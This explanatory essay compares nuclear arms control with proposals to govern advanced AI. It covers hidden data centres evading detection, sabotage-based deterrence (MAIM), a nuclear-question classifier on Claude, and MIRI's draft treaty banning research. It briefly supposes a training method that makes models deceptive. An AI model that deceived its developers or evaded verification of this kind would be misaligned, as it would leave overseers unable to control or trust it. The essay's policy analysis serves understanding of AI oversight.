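The most serious failures of nuclear safeguards involved places that states had not declared. Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked declared facilities, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to ones they visited. The world learned how advanced the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any place in a country on short notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors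 still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

A hidden data centre leaves no such traces once its chips are gone. Koopmanschap and Barten compared which parts of an AI treaty would fail first as dangerous training came to need fewer chips. They found that tracking new chips and controlling known sites would keep working fairly well, but that detecting hidden sites would fail first. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run some 10,000 H100s, about 600 times the limit in the MIRI draft. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might talk.

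The comparison leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would make the search even harder if people could use them for dangerous training. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants stricter control of AI, so their pessimism about this step does not help their own cause.

Referral to the Security Council would also work differently for AI. The Council can take months over a nuclear case because turning stolen plutonium into a bomb takes time, and inspectors may recover it first. By the time a council discussed an illegal AI model, its makers could have copied it to several countries. Inspectors could shut down the computers that trained it, but they could never be sure they had found every copy.

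Each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one, and Baker suggests that governments first build a limited system of AI controls with legal powers they can extend later. He estimates that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, and the IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022. But his estimate dates from 2023, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown more than threefold each year since. He also assumes that nobody can get around the rules by using ordinary chips.

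### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan much more ambitious than safeguards. An international authority would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. No state could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's timetable it would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge to make them. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent.

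Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the episode in 2021 for its lessons about AI, also blame the growing hostility of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, political manoeuvring in Washington and too much secrecy. In Hatz's summary, they argue that secrecy damaged the government's thinking and the trust that cooperation needed. They are more encouraged by how far the idea got. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led powerful people to consider giving up a monopoly on it, a proposal that would normally have sounded naive. A similar shock from AI might make radical plans respectable for a few years.

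The Baruch Plan had a sympathetic audience, but it failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on which side should give up its advantage first. The MIRI draft addresses this problem by giving the United States and China joint leadership, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead. These terms should make the offer more attractive to China than Baruch's was to the Soviet Union, but they give the United States less reason to make it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

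### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, required less of the great powers. Five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept safeguards. In return, they would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, which they have not achieved.

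President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, and the first IAEA inspections there revealed that it had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. It later withdrew from the treaty and built a bomb.

Baker finds that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although seven tried. No one is known to have even tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full safeguards. States seeking a bomb instead built secret facilities, which ordinary safeguards failed to detect in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. The Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but it has hardly faced a serious test. Iran is the only country known to have pursued weapons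 under it, and inspectors there found traces of uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

This is a good record at declared sites, and it suggests that inspection can deter cheating where inspectors are present. It is weaker evidence of how much the treaty itself achieved, because the great powers also used aid, pressure and threats to stop other countries from building bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small.

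The United States and China are the countries that most need inspecting for AI, but the NPT let its most powerful members keep their weapons. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are therefore a closer precedent. Under the strongest of these, each side reported its missiles and let the other inspect them between 10 and 28 times a year. Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under these treaties. The United States made it 26 years after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles took effect, charging Russia with developing a missile the treaty banned.

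The missile treaties could tolerate small violations, because a side with a thousand warheads has little to fear from a rival that hides another ten. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, could fail because of a single secret project, so it would need better verification than those treaties had.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), that rivals would keep such a treaty, and they propose relying on threats instead. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They think its AI counterpart, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is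 already taking shape.

A country that built a superintelligence before anyone else might be able to dominate its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, everyone might die. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage the project. They could start by spying and secretly interfering with a training run, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. Hendrycks and colleagues think a very large data centre would be almost impossible to protect. Building it underground would take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. A government that understands this should expect its attempt to fail and therefore not try.

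They want governments to keep this balance stable by telling each other which actions would provoke which response and by building large data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give governments a reason to accept inspections, because a country that can show its data centres only serve customers is less likely to have them attacked. On this view inspection supports deterrence, whereas in the MIRI draft it supports a ban.

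One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that rivals have to know which AI training run is dangerous, or they may strike a harmless project and miss the dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, since a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough. But AI developers have trouble predicting what a training run will produce, so spies who read all their messages might still not know which run is dangerous.

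Sabotage is also a much weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. An attack can delay an AI project, but its staff keep their knowledge and can store copies of the weights elsewhere. American and Israeli bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but its engineers kept their knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government that knows this history may decide that a threat of sabotage is a bluff.

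A MAIM threat could start a war if it isn't a bluff. Nuclear deterrence only requires each side to refrain from attacking, while MAIM requires one side to attack first, perhaps on the territory of a nuclear power, to stop something that has not happened yet. Starting with hidden sabotage lowers this risk somewhat. But if the victim cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary software fault, it won't learn what will happen if it continues its AI project.

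The threat also depends on large, visible targets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections could help in the distant future, when AI needs fewer computers or the computers are more scattered. If algorithms improve at the faster of the estimated rates, this may be only a few years away.

### The objection that AI is too general

Horowitz and Kahn think all these models start from the wrong kind of technology. Nuclear technology has one dominant military use and a modest civilian one, since nuclear plants supply less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of its military uses, such as planning supplies or analysing intelligence, are not weapons. AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, but so does training more physicists, and governments don't regulate physics doctorates as weapons. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel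 similarly said that AI was more like industrialisation than like a weapon.

If they are right, asking who should be allowed to have AI makes about as little sense as asking who should have been allowed to have factories. Governments regulated explosives, steam boilers, medicines and aircraft as each proved dangerous, rather than licensing industrialisation as a whole. Horowitz and Kahn similarly favour standards for particular uses, and name the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models. They worry that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" will divert governments' effort from this more practical work.

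Most verification proposals are narrower than this objection suggests. Baker deals only with training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and the MIRI draft would leave existing AI services running. Under either, a hospital that uses AI to read scans would not be inspected. Nuclear safeguards were also designed for a technology with civilian uses, and let countries run nuclear power plants while inspectors monitored the fuel. The agencies that Horowitz and Kahn prefer can be strict too. The Food and Drug Administration requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and no government requires that much of AI developers in general.

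Hatz's defence of nuclear history as a source of lessons is little help here, because an inspection agency needs something to inspect.

The objection is strongest when the dangerous ability comes from the same model that does the useful work. A model that finds software flaws can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and no measurement of its training will distinguish the two uses the way enrichment level distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material. Rules for particular uses fit that case better, but they offer little protection against a system that is dangerous before anyone uses it, which is what worries MIRI. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a superintelligence might give its owner a sudden and lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Much of the disagreement about applying nuclear-style controls to AI depends on how likely people think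 such an advantage is.

### Where governments stand in 2026

No government has adopted anything like nuclear safeguards for AI. The European Union has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The British government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

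In the United States, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported.

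Outside auditors resemble inspectors in some ways, as do the independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to place inside their companies. But an IAEA inspector works for an agency that the inspected state does not control and that can take its findings to the Security Council. The accord has no equivalent of referral to the Council. Trump has also said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

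After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. A channel of this kind could become the limited first system that Baker recommends, but neither government has announced that it will declare its chips or let the other count them.

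## Controls on research and publication

Limits on chips become less effective as researchers find ways to train capable models with fewer chips. Some people who want to stop dangerous AI therefore want to restrict research too. Secrecy mostly supplemented the control of uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons, but efforts to control AI might have to rely on secrecy much more.

### A bomb without scarce material

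In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In it, Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No such method exists, but if it did, governments could hardly control such common materials and would have to restrict knowledge of the method instead.

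Bostrom thinks controls on research and publication would fail if nuclear weapons could be made from common materials such as glass and batteries. Szilard would want to silence the physicists most likely to have the same idea, but explaining the danger would spread the knowledge, and without an explanation few would have reason to stop publishing. The government could ban nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, but it would have to close university departments without saying why. Some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the secret independently. After the first explosions in cities, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informants, police raids and constant electronic monitoring.

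From this Bostrom develops the hypothesis that, if technology keeps advancing, it may at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

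He concludes that a general defence against such inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world and much stronger global governance, sometimes before the invention appears. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on the blog Overcoming Bias, that he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that planning around unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. Universal surveillance carries its own risk, because a government could use it to make its rule permanent. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely an easily made weapon of mass destruction is, which the thought experiment does not estimate.

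Bostrom accepts that narrower measures can give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. This would again control something physical, which would not be possible with his imaginary bomb.

### The bird flu papers

Biology is closer to Bostrom's scenario than nuclear weapons are. Microbes reproduce, and a laboratory that studies them needs nothing like an enrichment plant. Practical skill is still a barrier, as it was for bomb designers. But governments have fewer materials and facilities to guard, so they have worried more about what scientists publish.

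In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and what health officials should watch for in wild viruses. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

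In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had never done this before. Health officials and researchers with a good reason were to receive the details privately, but nobody found a workable way to arrange this. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

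A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured full publication. At the end of March the board read revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final version to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

The board took up the question too late to have good options. The altered viruses already existed, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and two teams had reached similar results separately. No known attack has used the papers, but that is only weak evidence that publication was safe. It is also hard to measure how much the papers helped officials who monitor wild viruses.

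### American policy from 2012 to 2026

The US government then tried to identify dangerous experiments before anyone did them. A March 2012 policy required funding agencies to review "dual-use research of concern", meaning life science research that others could readily misuse. It covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed microbes and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities part of the responsibility for these reviews. That October the government also paused funding for certain experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were expected to make flu or two dangerous coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. It lifted the pause in 2017 and then reviewed such proposals one by one.

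In 2024 officials merged the two systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the new policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, but they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the replacement, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

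The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the policy's release date as 28 July. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The definition no longer depends on a list of microbes. It covers work with any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or weakening a vaccine's protection against it.

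Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition. An independent body will review doubtful proposals, normally within 90 days, and may check up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal is harmless. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report the danger can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

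American public money helped pay for the ferret experiments, which would probably not qualify for it now. But the policy does little about publication beyond saying that journals "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts. It does not yet ban privately funded work, which would take a new law. It also exempts purely computational research, even software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology projects.

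Much of this system does not exist yet. The review body is due by 18 October 2026, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed rules. Federally funded experiments that might be dangerous remain suspended until the new reviews are in place.

The funding ban would be hard to copy for AI because the leading AI companies do not need grants. Much research on dangerous microbes depends on public grants, so a government can prevent a lot of it by refusing to pay, which is legally much easier than forbidding publication.

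### When publication helps attackers

A published result can help both people who want to do harm and people who want to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to judge which group gains more. It leaves out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a result that gives more help to those who want to do harm can still be worth publishing.

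Attackers gain little from a publication if they could have discovered the result themselves or cannot apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the result but not to discover it. Who is in the zone depends on what researchers release. An idea mostly helps strong teams that had almost reached it. Working code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

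Publishing research helps defenders if it reveals a danger they did not know about, a remedy exists, and the remedy can be distributed at low cost. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can repair its program within weeks and send the repair to users over the internet. Nuclear knowledge does not meet them. A centrifuge design published in the 1960s would have brought a country closer to a bomb, but it would not have helped anyone build a better shelter.

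The comparison with software flaws has become less reassuring since 2020, because models such as GLM-5.3 can turn published patches into attacks. Publishing a patch still helps defenders, but only if they install it before attackers work out what it fixed.

Shevlane and Dafoe give a program that imitates voices as an example of a harder case. In 2019 criminals reportedly used one to pose as a company's chief executive by phone. Few fraudsters could invent such a program, but many could run one, so publishing the code and weights would help them a great deal. A paper describing only the general method would help them less, at least until somebody turned the method into a tool.

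Releasing a voice-cloning program would help defenders little, because people recognise each other by voice and no software update can change that habit. Software might detect fake voices, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag real speakers, and attackers could train their program to evade it. A company could protect large payments by calling back on a known number, but it would need only a simple warning to do this, not the code. Releasing the program therefore favours attackers. This balance changes over time, however. Voice cloning is now an ordinary commercial product, so withholding one more program would protect hardly anyone.

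Researchers often say that somebody else will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what they would want their whole field to do. This is good advice for a field that can act together. But Szilard's campaign failed because one team refused to join, and researchers who expect such a refusal have little reason to withhold their own results.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. They base their argument on a set of questions rather than measurements, so two careful people could answer them differently for the same paper.

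### Voluntary withholding and staged release

AI companies can withhold a result without a new law. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It then released them in stages. Before it finished, two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. OpenAI released the largest version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

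The students succeeded because OpenAI had published the method and the model was cheap to train. A leading model's weights are harder to reproduce today because training costs far more. Withholding methods offers less protection than withholding weights. OpenAI withheld the methods behind o1, but DeepSeek followed with a similar model within months.

GPT-2 also showed how hard it is to judge a danger in advance. OpenAI's fears may have been exaggerated, but being too cautious did little harm, because a company can always release a model later but can never recall it. This is the best argument for releasing models in stages. The argument is weaker for withholding a method that competitors are about to find, since waiting would not protect anyone for long.

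Voluntary restraint raises no free speech problem in the United States, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. But it hinders independent safety research, because outsiders cannot study a closed model's weights. Companies can give trusted researchers deeper access, but the companies then choose who examines their work. They may also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

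### Filtering questions about nuclear weapons

A company can also let the public use a model but block some of its answers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons, began assessing the nuclear risks of Anthropic's models in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had developed a classifier, a program that tries to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, according to Anthropic, which had begun using it on conversations with Claude.

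Anthropic could hardly have done this well alone, because judging whether an answer reveals a nuclear secret requires knowing the secret, and the officials who know it are not allowed to share it. The NNSA instead gave the company a list of warning signs that the agency was allowed to share.

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 nuclear conversations is worrying, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag about a hundred harmless conversations for each worrying one. A company that closed accounts automatically would shut out students and reactor engineers, so somebody has to check the flagged conversations before closing an account.

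The filter does not stop anyone from reading a library book or using an open-weight model, and a would-be bomb maker still needs fissile material. But it barely hinders safety research, and a company that adopts it voluntarily raises few free speech problems. It also avoids much of the difficulty of predicting which information is dangerous, because the NNSA has eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons, whereas nobody has comparable experience with dangerous ideas about AI.

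### Making AI research secret from birth

If governments do not trust companies to keep AI research secret, they could classify it. Under the born-secret doctrine used for nuclear weapons, a dangerous training method would be secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a student working at home. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's proposed treaty, Aaron Scher (2025) mentions the doctrine as a precedent for restricting research, but calls it relatively extreme and controversial.

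Scher and colleagues point to other American precedents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid inventors to publish or use what they describe in a patent application. Export rules can require a company to get a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. Until 1996 the government treated encryption as a military export. It failed to contain the RSA algorithm, which suggests that mathematics is hard to restrict when people can use it immediately.

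Court decisions about encryption also bear on AI. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though it accepted that national security might justify some regulation. The *Progressive* case ended before a higher court could rule on the born-secret doctrine. A similar rule for AI would probably be harder to defend, because Judge Warren relied on the danger of nuclear war, whereas a more efficient training method does no harm by itself and has many peaceful uses.

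The law would also bind only people within one country's jurisdiction. Chinese developers would keep making discoveries and could publish them, as DeepSeek did with its recipe for R1. American laboratories would then know the published methods, but their researchers could not openly discuss improvements to them.

Officials would also struggle to define which AI research should be secret. Nuclear law can refer to weapons and particular materials, but in AI the same mathematics can improve a chatbot, a translation program and a model of proteins. A definition broad enough to include ideas whose importance nobody had yet recognised would cover much of computer science.

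Either kind of control would hinder safety researchers. Many would need security clearances, which foreigners often cannot get. One laboratory might discover that a common training method makes models deceptive but be unable to warn another. Officials could exempt safety findings from the controls, but explaining why a method fails may also reveal how it works.

### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft international agreement, which would ban much AI research. They acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary.

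They give three reasons why a limit on training compute would not be enough. First, steady gains in efficiency would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Second, progress can come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. Third, somebody might find a way to build AI that needs far less compute than deep learning, which would make the treaty's limits on chips nearly useless.

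The draft sets these limits on training:

| Type of training | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| New models | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| New models | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The lower limit for existing models exists because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Some of these models have public weights that nobody can withdraw, but a treaty can still forbid large improvements to the models. For monitored training, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

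The numbers are provisional. In Scher's talk that August, the draft let people keep about eight H100 chips outside monitored sites, and by November the limit had risen to 16.

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- Training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to develop.
- Methods for training across scattered sites or evading the limits on compute.
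- Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research office would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which they would have to prevent. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing banned research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

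### Checking what researchers are working on

Research is harder to inspect than chips because ideas cannot be counted. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on related ones. Governments would also track where these people work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. An unapproved method found in a monitored training run would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

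They think this may be feasible because few people do the most advanced work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Officials could know the few hundred critical staff by name, but watching everyone who might have a useful idea would come closer to the surveillance in Bostrom's thought experiment.

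If one country suspected a secret project in another, it could request an inspection at short notice. An executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, would have to agree, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The other could still rely on its spies. As a last resort, the draft treaty allows countries to sabotage or bomb a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. It also requires any country that withdraws to remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

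Scher and colleagues say that small groups working on new kinds of AI with ordinary computers would be hard to detect. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. They also concede that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, harm industry, put secrets at risk and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. Because the draft leaves most AI chips in place, a country that broke the agreement might be able to build a dangerous system quickly. Scher and colleagues propose starting with smaller steps towards trust and transparency.

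A worldwide ban deals with independent rediscovery better than national secrecy does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, developers in other countries would catch up within a couple of years. The ban's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on near-universal membership. Such a ban has some public support. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

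Free speech law would be a serious obstacle in the United States, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. A ban on teaching and publishing would probably be much more vulnerable in court than a restriction on large training runs, since running a data centre is conduct rather than speech. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start with funding and publication, but only funding looks like a legally safe start for the United States.

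The approved list reduces the need to predict which methods are dangerous, because developers must justify a new method before they use it in a monitored run. This safeguard doesn't cover small experiments. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages. An official might well have allowed that work under the draft's exemption for particular uses.

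The effect on safety research is harder to judge. The technical body could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, and researchers could continue to study existing models. But safety research can also make AI more capable. A strict ban might have stopped researchers from training models on human ratings of their answers, a method that began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

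Under the draft, the restrictions could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they study. They would have to build that record mainly by working on existing systems and new ones within the limits. They could not study faults that appear only in more capable systems, and nobody would know how well their solutions would work on those systems. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think building such systems to study them is the greater danger.
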